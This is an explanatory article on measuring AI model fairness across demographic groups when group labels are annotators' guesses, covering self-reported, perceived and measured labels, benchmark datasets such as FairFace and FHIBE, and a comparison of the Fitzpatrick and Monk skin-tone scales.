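# Evaluating model behaviour across groups when group labels are annotator guesses

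## What a group label is and why it is often guessed

A group label is a category, such as race, gender, age band or skin tone, that someone attaches to a person or an image so that evaluators can compare an AI model's behaviour across groups and find out whether it works worse for some people than for others. Much of the test data, though, involves people who never stated their group. Annotators, who may be trained experts or crowd workers doing small paid tasks online, then guess the group from the face or the text. Some of the guesses are wrong, so the comparison includes people placed in the wrong group.

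### Results by group and the gap

A model can score well on a whole test set even if it works badly for a minority of people. So evaluators split the test set by group and compute a score for each group. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) call this disaggregated measurement in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*.

A face detector is a program that draws a box around every face in a picture. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for face detectors, counts a face as found if the program's box overlaps closely enough with the correct box on file. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 faces from each of two groups, A and B, and the detector misses 200 in group A and 100 in group B. Its failure rates are 20% for A and 10% for B. The gap, meaning the difference between two groups in some measure of model behaviour, is 10 percentage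 points.

Papers vary in how they summarise differences among more than two groups. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) reports the difference between the two groups farthest apart. Moussi and colleagues report the standard deviation, across groups, of the share of faces found, which for the detector above is 5 points rather than 10. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check first which measure each one uses.

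The gap between groups also doesn't show how well a model performs overall. Khazaie and colleagues showed photographs of faces to eight vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures in words) and asked some questions that can't be answered from a face, such as whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. Llama-3.2-Vision failed to answer "cannot tell" on 99% of these questions, yet its gap between groups in this failure rate was the smallest of the eight, at 0.7 points. When failures are rare, the gap can also be small even though one group's failure rate is several times the other's. If a model fails 2% of one group and 0.5% of another, the gap is only 1.5 points, but people in the first group experience failures four times as often.

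A gap between groups is also not enough to identify its cause. Moussi and colleagues dropped every image with extreme blur, tiny faces or heavily hidden faces before they compared groups. If the photographs of Asian people had been blurrier than the rest, the detector would have done worse on them because of the blur rather than ethnicity.

### Self-reported, perceived and measured labels

None of this arithmetic can start until every face has a label, and it matters who supplied it.

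A self-reported label is the category that people give for themselves. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) introduced Casual Conversations, a dataset with about fifteen one-minute videos of each of 3,011 people. The participants stated their own age and gender, but annotators assigned their skin tone, so a single dataset can mix self-reported labels with annotators' judgements.

A perceived label is the category that an onlooker assigns to a person from appearance or text. In WIDER-FAIR, a single annotator judged the ethnicity and sex of every face, and Moussi and colleagues stress that the labels record only perception. A perceived label describes the picture more than the person. For example, Barack Obama's skin tone looks different in two of the WIDER-FAIR photographs because of the lighting.

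A measured label comes from an instrument or a formula. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) computed the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines the lightness and yellowness of skin into one number that is lower for darker skin. They calculated it from the pixels of photographs, so it also varies with lighting. They found that it could not separate White from East Asian faces, since it measures skin colour rather than race. A colour meter held against the skin avoids most of the lighting problem, but the person has to be present. No instrument measures race or gender, so those labels come from asking the person or guessing.

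Age clearly shows how a perceived label can differ from a fact about the person. ChaLearn's *APPA-REAL database* contains 7,591 images, each labelled with the person's real age and an apparent age, which is the average of around 38 onlookers' guesses. Averaging that many guesses gives a stable apparent age, with a standard error of 0.3, but it can still be wrong. If a 45-year-old woman looks 38, the average will stay near 38 even if another forty people guess.

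### Why evaluators guess

Group labels are most often guessed because the people who built the dataset had no contact with the people in the pictures. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) recount in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that the builders of early face databases often recruited people and photographed them in a studio. Those builders could have asked people which group they belonged to. Later databases needed far more faces, so their builders began scraping images, or copying them in bulk from public websites. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared 27 image datasets that researchers have used to test fairness. Most were scraped, directly or by way of an older dataset, and only four came with any mention of the subjects' consent.

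WIDER FACE, the dataset on which WIDER-FAIR is built, contains 393,703 faces in 32,203 images of scenes such as parades, concerts and traffic, but no demographic information. Two common datasets for gaze estimation (working out where a person is looking) also lack this information. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) added ethnicity and gender labels to them by using software to guess, then having a human annotator correct obvious mistakes.

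Asking is also legally delicate. European law counts racial or ethnic origin among its special categories of personal data, as National Law Review notes, and organisations may process such data only on limited grounds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, widened those grounds somewhat. Its new Article 4a, in the text that *AI Act Documents* reproduces, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, adds the condition that anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose. Guessing spares the evaluator from finding the people and collecting their consent, but it does not obviously escape these rules, since a file of guessed ethnicities for identifiable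 people is still a file about their ethnicity.

That saving is large. For FHIBE, a benchmark whose subjects described themselves, Xiang and colleagues paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and about $450,000 more in fixed costs such as legal services and quality checks. They discarded 5,855 of the images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and released 10,318. The total cost was roughly $74 per released image, excluding the working time of the 25 researchers, engineers and project managers involved.

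Paying for self-reported labels does not solve every problem, because people who agree to take part tend to produce tidier pictures than those a model will process in use. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) makes this criticism of self-reported datasets in general. Xiang and colleagues note that the second version of Casual Conversations and the Chicago Face Database show people facing the camera, mostly indoors, with only head and shoulders in view. An evaluator will learn little from these pictures about whether a car's camera detects pedestrians at dusk.

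Generated images are a harder case because the faces don't belong to real people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of eight image generators, used software to sort the faces by gender, race and age. It presented the gender result as the share of male-coded and female-coded faces, not as anyone's identity. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) instead started from photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, and placed each generated face with the group it most resembled. Drawn faces raise the same difficulty, and *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of 100,000 images, includes art, cartoons and sketches along with photographs. When a face belongs to nobody, its label can only be a perceived one, and calling that label "correct" can only mean that other onlookers would agree.

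### What annotators guess

Annotators usually label people in images by gender presentation (how masculine or feminine a person looks), age band, race and skin tone. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) reports that the annotators of MIAP, a set of extra labels for part of the Open Images collection, chose between predominantly masculine, predominantly feminine and unknown. For skin tone, annotators match the person to a numbered scale, most often the six-type Fitzpatrick scale or the ten-swatch Monk scale.

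Age and race categories vary between benchmarks. Khazaie and colleagues count people as senior from age 60, while Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, start their oldest band after 65, so a man of 62 changes group between the two even if annotators judge his age correctly. For race, the gaze study has three categories, WIDER-FAIR has four and FairFace has seven. FairFace separates East Asian from Southeast Asian faces and counts Latino as a race, whereas WIDER-FAIR has a single Asian category and no Latino one. WIDER-FAIR's annotator could also mark a face as "other", which removed the whole image from the dataset.

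In text, a researcher may guess an author's gender or ethnic background from a first name or surname, or guess that an author is Black because a post has features of African American English. With captioned images, words in the caption may stand in for a label on the picture. Hall and colleagues point out that caption writers mention gender unevenly, and may write "female doctor" for a woman but only "doctor" for a man because they expect a doctor to be a man. In Visual Genome, a large collection of captioned images, annotators often used "mother" and "child" for pairs of animals, so these words do not reliably indicate people.

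### How the practice spread

Guessed labels existed before 2018, but they became a standard tool for testing fairness that year. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* audit ran commercial gender classifiers on photographs of parliamentarians, whose gender and skin type had been judged by annotators, and found that the classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women. For FairFace, a much larger dataset released in 2019, Kärkkäinen and Joo had three crowd workers judge the race, gender and age group of each face, kept any answer that at least two of them shared, and called the result ground truth.

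Builders of face-image databases often did not explain how they chose their group labels. Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 92 such databases in 2020 and found 33 with a gender label on every image, 15 of which also had race labels. The builders explained how they had arrived at the gender labels for only four of the 33 databases, and at the race labels for six of the 15.

Casual Conversations introduced self-reported group labels in 2021, but they remain uncommon. The table lists the main image benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026.

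| Benchmark | Size | Who assigned the group labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | over 20,000 images | software, with a human annotator as check | AICIP |
| FairFace | 108,501 images | three crowd workers per face | Kärkkäinen and Joo |
| MIAP | 100,000 images | annotators | Gustafson and colleagues |
| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | trained annotators | Gustafson and colleagues |
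| Face4FairShifts | 100,000 images | annotators | *Face4FairShifts* |
| WIDER-FAIR | 16,256 images | one annotator | Moussi and colleagues |
| Casual Conversations | 45,186 videos, 3,011 people | participants for age and gender, annotators for skin tone | *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* |
| FHIBE | 10,318 images, 1,981 people | participants | Xiang and colleagues |

A new paper can rely on group labels that were guessed years earlier. The FairLens tests cover eight models, including GPT-5.2, but their group labels come from UTKFace, a 2017 dataset. AICIP, the research group behind UTKFace, says on its web page that an algorithm called DEX estimated each person's age, gender and race and that a human annotator double-checked the estimates. Khazaie and colleagues accurately write that they infer no demographic labels of their own, but the labels they use are still guesses, made nine years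 earlier.

An evaluator who works with guessed labels has to ask whether the guesses are right and, if some are wrong, how the errors affect the gap between groups. Counting the errors is not enough to answer the second question. In the face-detector example, putting the same number of faces in the wrong group could shrink the 10-point gap or widen it, depending on whether the detector found or missed those faces.

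## Deciding what the label should stand for

Whether a guessed label is correct depends on its target, meaning what the label should stand for. Suppose a woman with one Black and one white parent describes herself as Black, most strangers take her for white, and a colour meter gives her skin a reading in the middle of the range. If an annotator labels her photograph "White", the label is wrong as a record of her identity, right as a record of how she looks to others, and too vague to check as a record of skin colour. An evaluator therefore has to fix the target before anyone can count errors.

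The choice of target also changes the gap, even when every label is correct. In the face-detector example, the program misses 200 of 1,000 faces in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose those groups are self-reported, and 100 people in A look to nearly everyone like members of B. The detector misses 10 of them. Grouping by appearance moves all 100 into B, so the failure rate becomes 190 out of 900 for A (21.1%) and 110 out of 1,100 for B (10%). The gap is 10 points by self-report and 11.1 points by perception.

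### Identity, perception or optics

Which target fits depends on how the system could fail people. If a system has to treat people according to who they are, the target has to be self-report. For example, a model that captions photographs may call someone "he", "she" or "they", and only that person can settle which is right. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, on photographs of people who had stated their own pronouns. CLIP often got the gender wrong when someone's hair did not match the stereotype, as with people who use he/him pronouns and have long hair. An annotator might make the same mistake for the same reason, and the evaluation would then count the model's error as correct.

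In other cases the harm depends on how people look to others. Xiang and colleagues also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what crimes the people in the photographs had committed. A photograph can't show this, but BLIP-2 gave toxic replies, more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. The model receives only pixels, so its replies can't depend on ancestry that isn't visible. A man with a Ghanaian grandfather whom everyone takes for white may count as having African ancestry in this test, yet he is unlikely to trigger the stereotype. A perceived label would fit this harm better than the self-reported ancestry that the test used.

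Face detectors sometimes fail on dark skin because it reflects less light, and a badly exposed photograph gives them few features to work with. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type partly for this reason. *Gender Shades* points out, in a passage that Scheuerman and colleagues quote, that default camera settings suit lighter-skinned people. How subjects identify themselves, or how strangers would classify them, doesn't affect the exposure, so in these cases the label should stand for skin colour. Ideally an instrument measures it, but an annotator can match the skin to a skin-tone scale instead.

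The faces in generated images belong to nobody, so the label can only stand for how viewers perceive them. This is also the right target for most questions about image generators. If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, the harm comes from what viewers see. The evaluator still has to decide which viewers' perceptions the label should reflect, since people in Lagos and Oslo may assign the same face to different groups.

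For race, the options are more specific than these. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) follow the sociologist Wendy Roth in treating race as several measurable dimensions, each suited to studying different outcomes.

| Dimension of race | How researchers record it | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | open-ended question to the person | voting, social networks, attitudes |
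| Racial self-classification | the box a person ticks on a form | population change, disease rates |
| Observed race, from appearance | an interviewer's first impression | racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after interaction | an interviewer's judgement once language, accent or surname is known | discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | asking people what race others take them for | perceived discrimination |
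| Phenotype | skin colour, hair, eyes, shape of nose and lips | discrimination, segregation, health care |

The dimensions can differ for one person, and they can change. Hanna and colleagues cite evidence that people's self-identification changes with their class position and even with an arrest record. An evaluator who picks the wrong dimension may misstate a disparity or miss part of it, so Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one where possible. In support of this, Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one, although part of the difference may come from the finer split, because small groups produce more extreme scores by chance.

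### Testing labels for race and gender

A target can still be hard to measure once it has been chosen. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, an abstract idea such as socioeconomic status, and its operationalisation, the procedure that turns the idea into data. Income is a common operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but it misclassifies a rich artist who earns little. They argue that race and gender are "essentially contested" constructs, which people understand in several, sometimes conflicting, ways that vary between cultures and over time. No single set of categories can capture all of these understandings, so whoever builds the labels should state which one they have chosen and then test the labels for reliability and validity.

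Reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach focus on whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated later, if what is being measured has not changed. An annotator who labels a photograph "Latino" in March and "White" in June fails this test. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between different raters because, they say, it matters less for quantitative models. For guessed labels, agreement between raters matters at least as much as consistency over time, because a dataset's labels often come from many annotators who may apply the categories differently.

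Validity means that the measurement captures what it should. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and four of them carry over directly to group labels:

- Content validity asks whether the categories cover the construct. A gender label with two options leaves out non-binary people.
- Convergent validity asks whether the label agrees with a measure that researchers have already validated. Agreement with a poor measure gives false comfort, since two teams of annotators who share a stereotype will also agree.
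- Discriminant validity asks whether the label has picked up something else. If annotators more readily mark people in suits as white, the label partly measures clothing.
- Consequential validity asks what happens when people use the labels, including whether their use hardens the categories.

None of these is a pass or a fail; validity comes in degrees, and the evaluator has to argue for it.

Self-reports need testing too. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts, so the errors depended on gender. Jacobs and Wallach still prefer self-reports for race and gender, and they call inference from observable traits "fraught" even when it has been carefully tested.

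### Racial categories across four face datasets

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial categories with the same names are applied to faces in the same way across datasets. They used four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) with the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 80% of the faces and labels to learn how race was assigned in that dataset. They then ran all four classifiers on the same faces and compared their predictions.

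On faces held back from training, each classifier matched its own dataset's labels 81% to 93% of the time. On the other three datasets, each classifier's average fell to between 72% and 81%. The classifier trained on BFW, which contains only 800 people, did worst on FairFace, where it matched 64% of the labels.

Khan and Fu compared categories using Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Averaged over the four datasets, the classifiers agreed most about faces in the Black category (0.78), followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). The lowest single value was 0.44, for the faces that FairFace labels White. In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the disagreements clustered on particular people.

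High agreement on a category does not mean that its labels are accurate. Khan and Fu also ran the classifiers on 298 photographs they had collected of people from eight ethnic groups. Agreement was nearly complete for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94) and high for Gambians (0.89), but much lower for Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochis (0.35). The exact values are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, but the differences between groups are large. Khan and Fu conclude that each category centres on a stereotype. They think the classifiers agree about Black faces because all four datasets contain a narrow range of them.

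The classifiers might also disagree because the datasets contain different faces, even if all the annotators follow the same rules. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For every dataset except LAOFIW, these three classifiers agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers did, despite having a third of the training data. Khan and Fu took this as a sign that the datasets use conflicting rules for assigning race. The test doesn't quite settle the question, because the three parts of a dataset share a source of photographs as well as labelling rules. Either way, an evaluator may find a gap between "White" and "South Asian" faces in one dataset but not in another, even though the model has not changed.

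### The objection to guessing identity

Some critics hold that nobody should guess identity from appearance. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed 58 papers on software that recognises gender from images. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary and 72.4% treated it as unchangeable. Software built on these assumptions has no correct answer for a non-binary person and is especially likely to misclassify transgender people. Keyes cites research that links misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma, and argues that an error rate which falls disproportionately on one population is discrimination, even if every method makes some errors and trans people are few. Keyes's argument concerns software, but annotators who must choose between the same two options will also mislabel every non-binary person. Nearly all the databases with gender labels that Scheuerman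 and colleagues reviewed offered only two options.

Guessed labels also hide how well a model works for the people they mislabel. If annotators can choose only "masculine" or "feminine", the model's failures with non-binary people count towards those two groups' failure rates, and the evaluation cannot show a gap for non-binary people. If annotators label a trans woman as a man, the model's failures with her count towards the rate for men. Keyes makes a similar point about social media research, where researchers are unable to study communities that the software cannot classify.

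The same problem arises for people of mixed race. Scheuerman and colleagues report that in MORPH, a face database, people whose race was hard to guess from photographs were all assigned to "Other". A gap for that group would mean little, since its members may share nothing except being hard to classify. WIDER-FAIR drops any image with an "other" face, which removes such people from the evaluation.

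Hanna and colleagues worry more generally that sorting people by appearance encourages researchers to treat race as a fixed physical trait, when it is a product of history and institutions. Detailed coding of facial features also comes close to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. But they don't want evaluators to drop race, because it affects how people live whether or not a dataset records it. They also reject a proposal to replace racial categories with "race-like" groups that an algorithm finds in data, partly because people would still read those groups as races.

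The main reply to the objection is that many gaps would go unmeasured without guesses. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes developers who had no good data and decided not to check for bias, which it calls "ethics nihilism". *Gender Shades* itself depended on guessed labels. A company without labels will find no gap, but its model may still fail some groups more than others, and those may be the people the objection is meant to protect.

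This reply is convincing when the target is perception, because self-reports would not supply the right label and an evaluator who openly calls the label "perceived" makes no claim about anyone's identity. It is much weaker when the target is identity. Annotators, however many there are, cannot identify non-binary people from photographs, so an evaluator needs self-reports to measure how a model treats them. Guessed labels also support only modest conclusions. Hall and colleagues inferred gender from existing annotations in their own tests. They use the resulting gaps as a guide to a model's errors and say that such gaps cannot certify a model as fair.

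### FHIBE and the self-report alternative

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues presented in *Nature* in November 2025, shows what is involved in asking people for their own group labels. Its 1,981 subjects come from 81 countries and areas, and they signed consent forms written to comply with the EU's data protection law. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony AI has committed to replacing withdrawn images as far as possible. Users may test models for bias with the images, but may train models on them only to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias.

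Subjects in FHIBE gave their pronouns instead of their gender, because pronouns are usually more public, and their ancestry instead of their race, because racial categories differ from country to country. They could choose several ancestries or write in their own answer. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists natural skin tone, which only the subject could report, separately from apparent skin tone in the picture, which quality checkers could revise.

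All this is expensive. Collection alone cost $10.75 per image, compared with $1.08 for GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects. The median payment to FHIBE's subjects was twelve times the local minimum wage.

FHIBE includes no children and nobody from countries under US sanctions, and participants had to pass a short English test. Only 4.4% of the images come from Europe and 6% from North America, while 44.7% come from Africa. The dataset has no race labels, so an evaluator can't use it to compare Black and white Americans directly. When Xiang and colleagues combined age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, so one more failure in a median-sized group raises its failure rate by 11 percentage points.

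FHIBE's pictures are also easier than those in scraped datasets. People are closer to the camera and to the centre of the frame, which probably helped models score better on FHIBE in many tasks. Such differences can even reverse a gap between groups. Person detectors did better for darker skin on FHIBE, but better for lighter skin on FACET, where annotators had judged skin tone. For one detector, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone among FHIBE images that showed most of the body. The results on the two benchmarks may therefore differ because of the pictures, and the difference alone does not show that FACET's guessed labels are wrong.

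No one can fully check the self-reports either. Hutiri and Hoag state that no reliability test was possible for age, pronouns or ancestry, and the team looked only for systematic errors. Vendors paid more for people from groups that were hard to recruit, which gave some participants a reason to lie or send in a stranger's photograph. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then searched the web for 400 of the remaining 2,017 subjects. They found 14 of them (3.5%) online and removed those too. At the same rate, a similar search of the roughly 1,600 other subjects would find more than 50 online, though some of them may have submitted their own pictures.

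A company also can't use FHIBE to measure how its product treats its own customers, whose photographs may look quite different, and the dataset contains no text written by its subjects. In either case, the evaluator has to ask the people concerned or rely on annotators' guesses.

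## Choosing between the Fitzpatrick and Monk skin-tone scales

Most evaluators who ask annotators to guess skin colour use one of two scales. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. The Monk scale has ten colour swatches from light to dark, and the annotator picks the closest match. The Monk scale suits most new image data better, but its advantage in the published tests is fairly small, and much of the older data has Fitzpatrick labels.

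### From sunburn to skin colour

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick published his skin types in the 1975 article "Soleil et peau" ("Sun and skin"). They helped doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease, as Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*. The scale began with four types for fairer skin. The two darker types came later, according to *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, a study of automated skin-tone analysis.

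Fitzpatrick type I skin always burns and never tans. Type II burns easily and tans poorly, type III burns first and then tans, and type IV burns little and tans easily. Type V rarely burns and type VI never does, and both tan to a dark colour. Doctors determine the type by asking patients how their skin reacts to the sun. In the hospital study *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, by Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), patients described how their skin would react to an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and a dermatologist assigned a type from the answer.

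A photograph doesn't show how skin reacts to sunlight, so when computer-vision researchers took up the Fitzpatrick scale, their annotators picked the type whose usual colour seemed to match the face. The labels then stood for colour, although their definitions still described reactions to sunlight. The *Gender Shades* audit of 2018 labelled its parliamentarians this way. By 2022 the scale was popular with technology companies for checking products, including facial recognition and smartwatch heart-rate sensors, for colour bias, as BusinessWorld reported in *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias*.

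Sun sensitivity and skin colour are related, but two people of the same colour can burn differently, so a doctor might give them different Fitzpatrick types while an annotator gives them the same one. For historical reasons, the Fitzpatrick scale also has little detail for darker skin, on which cameras and optical sensors often perform worst.

### Monk's ten swatches

Ellis Monk is a Harvard sociologist who studies colorism, or unequal treatment based on skin shade. A *Wired* report quoted on UMBC's website dates his scale to 2019. Monk drew on fieldwork in the United States and Brazil to choose the colours, according to the Harvard Gazette (2022). Google's responsible-AI researchers had contacted him, and they learned of his scale while looking for an alternative to Fitzpatrick. Google released the scale for anyone to use in May 2022 (*A closer look at the research to help AI see more skin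 tones*) and began building it into its products, such as a filter for make-up searches.

Monk kept the scale short on purpose. He told Medical Brief that people struggle to tell shades apart when there are more than ten or twelve, and that "no scale, even one with 150 points, can represent every skin tone".

The choice of these ten shades is harder to defend because, as Weir and colleagues point out, no public document explains how Monk selected or spaced them, although their colour values are public. If the spacing is uneven, annotators will confuse some neighbouring swatches more often than others, and a one-shade difference may represent a larger difference in skin tone at one end of the scale than at the other. There is some sign of this problem in *Facial color matching in optical see-through augmented reality*, which measured the ten swatches and derived only six target tones from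 them, partly to avoid tones that looked redundant. The more recent Colorimetric Skin Tone scale instead takes its swatches from instrument readings of people's skin.

### Lightness and the individual typology angle

To check either scale against an instrument, researchers need a way to express skin colour in numbers. They usually take it from CIELAB, a standard colour system with three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The coordinate a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness and yellowness:

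ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Suppose a colorimeter held against someone's forearm reads L* = 65 and b* = 18. Then (65 − 50)/18 is 0.833, and the ITA is the angle with that tangent, 39.8°. For darker skin with L* = 30 and b* = 15, the ratio is −20/15, or −1.333, and the ITA is −53.1°. ITA is positive for skin lighter than the midpoint of the lightness scale and negative for darker skin.

Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues list the usual ITA bands: very light above 55°, light from 41° to 55°, intermediate from 28° to 41°, tan from 10° to 28°, brown from −30° to 10°, and dark below −30°. The intermediate band spans only 13 degrees, compared with 40 for brown and 60 for dark. Weir and colleagues trace the bands to more than 35,000 readings, all from people of European ancestry. The original bands stopped at tan, and researchers added the darker ones later, much as happened with Fitzpatrick's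 types. For this reason, Weir and colleagues used ITA only as a continuous number.

ITA also depends on b*, not just lightness. If two people both have a lightness of 30, but one has a b* of 15 and the other has a b* of 20, their ITAs are −53.1° and −45°. A rule that counts skin as very dark at −50° or below would include only the first person.

### Both scales against a colorimeter

Weir and colleagues recruited 64 adult patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, with 10 to 12 people of each Fitzpatrick type. They marked up to 13 moles or other lesions on each patient, along with a set of standard sites such as the forehead, forearm and sole of the foot, for a total of 1,329 skin sites. Two raters independently matched the sites to the Monk scale and to the Pantone SkinTone Guide, a commercial set of 138 swatches. The researchers also took three colorimeter readings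 at each standard site on 47 of the patients.

The two raters' agreement on the Monk scale was 0.75, measured by weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less heavily than large ones. It reached 0.80 on the abdomen, forearm and inner upper arm. With Pantone's many swatches, agreement was only 0.45 for depth of colour and 0.37 for undertone, which supports Monk's view that people can't use a very long scale. The colorimeter was more consistent than either scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98 across repeated readings.

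These figures don't show that raters agree more on Monk than on Fitzpatrick. The Fitzpatrick types came from patients' answers about sunburn, so there were no pairs of visual ratings to compare. Both raters came from the same cultural setting, and raters from elsewhere might have matched the swatches differently.

Weir and colleagues next asked whether sites with the same label had similar measured colours. They plotted L* against b* for 501 sites and scored how well each scale's categories formed separate clusters. On the Davies-Bouldin index, where a lower score means tighter and better separated clusters, Monk scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick 10.59. The silhouette index, which compares each site's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, was close to 0 for all three scales, so the categories overlap heavily on every scale. Weir and colleagues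 call Monk's clustering only slightly better.

Fitzpatrick scored poorly partly because of the study's design. Each patient has a single Fitzpatrick type, which has to cover both a pale sole and a tanned forearm, whereas the raters could give each site its own Monk shade. Comparing patients at one body site at a time removes this disadvantage. Fitzpatrick still had the weakest clusters at most sites by the Davies-Bouldin index, although Pantone did worst at every site by silhouette score.

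Annotators rarely see the person, so the results from photographs matter more for image datasets. At least four weeks after the clinic visits, one of the raters judged the standard sites again from whole-body photographs. On average, the ratings from white-light photographs were 0.70 of a Monk shade lighter than the rater's in-person ratings, and those from cross-polarised photographs, where filters remove the shine from the skin, were 0.15 of a shade darker. Agreement with the in-person ratings was 0.61 for white light and 0.66 for cross-polarised light, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Agreement can therefore be substantial even when the labels from photographs are consistently lighter.

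Close-up photographs of the skin gave worse results. ITA values computed from their pixels barely agreed with the colorimeter, with intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.19. Weir and colleagues also had 1,327 users of a medical labelling app guess Fitzpatrick types from close-ups of the lesions. The majority guess matched the dermatologist's type for 55.8% of the lesions. It matched for 79.6% of type VI lesions and 74.2% of type I lesions, but for only 36.1% of type IV lesions. People seem to recognise the ends of the scale more easily than the middle.

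### Scores from a melanoma classifier

An evaluator mainly wants a scale that reveals differences in how a model behaves. To test this, Weir and colleagues ran ADAE, a program that had won a melanoma-detection competition, on 587 photographs of lesions. Dermatologists had just examined the patients and sent any suspicious lesions for biopsy, so the researchers assumed the rest were harmless. ADAE gives each photograph a risk score from 0 to 100%, and a high score in this test was probably a false alarm.

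The scores were distributed similarly across Fitzpatrick types, except type VI, and across Monk shades, except shades 8 and 9, where the average was higher. Weir and colleagues compared pairs of groups using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all score levels, between the shares of the two groups that score below a given level. The statistic increased with the distance between groups on both scales, but it increased more on the Monk scale. They suggest that Monk may therefore be the more sensitive scale for testing fairness.

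The evidence for this is thin because few lesions were on very dark skin. Only 27 had Monk shade 8, 11 had shade 9, and none had shade 10. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic tends to be larger in small samples. If skin tone had no effect on the scores, the statistic would still average a little under 0.3 between Monk shades 1 and 9 (53 and 11 lesions), compared with about 0.12 between Fitzpatrick types I and VI (92 and 99 lesions). Some of Monk's apparent sensitivity is probably due to its smaller groups. The test also covers only false alarms, so it can't show whether the classifier misses more melanomas on dark skin.

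### Who feels represented, and who counts as dark

Google argued for the Monk scale partly on grounds of inclusion. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024) asked 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick, Monk and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty, a cosmetics brand. Respondents found Fitzpatrick less inclusive than the other two, especially if they were women, had darker skin or belonged to an ethnic minority. They felt about as well represented by the Monk scale, which has only ten shades, as by the Fenty one.

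The survey result is a good reason to prefer Monk when people label themselves, since someone who can't find their own colour may give a careless answer. It is weak evidence about whether a stranger will pick the right swatch from a photograph. The survey also covered only one country, and the designer of one of the scales was among its authors.

The choice of scale can greatly change the make-up of a group. In *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026) assessed 789 adults with three visual scales and two instruments. The Monk scale had the widest range of lightness of the three visual scales, and Monk was also a co-author of this paper. The researchers then sorted the same people into light, medium and dark by several methods.

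| Rule for counting someone as dark | Share of the 789 adults |
|---|---|
| ITA below −50° | 7% |
| ITA below −30° | 14% |
| Monk scale | 16% |
| Identifies as Black or African American | 23% |
| Fitzpatrick type, judged by eye | 26% |

About 205 people counted as dark when judged by eye on the Fitzpatrick scale, but only about 55 did under the strictest rule based on individual typology angle (ITA). A study could therefore report a diverse sample while including few people with very dark skin. Lipnick and colleagues conclude that the usual ITA limit for dark skin, −30°, is too light. They also found a wide range of skin colours within every racial category, so race is a poor substitute for a skin-tone label.

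The choice of rule also changes the measured gap between groups. Suppose the face detector from earlier misses 20% of people with an ITA below −50° and 10% of everyone else. With the strict rule, the gap is 10 points. Suppose also that the 205 people judged dark by eye include all 55 people with an ITA below −50°. The detector misses 11 of those 55 and 15 of the other 150, which is 12.7% of the 205, so the gap shrinks to 2.7 points. It shrinks because the detector misses the other 150 at the same rate as everyone else, which lowers the group's overall failure rate.

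### The case for keeping Fitzpatrick

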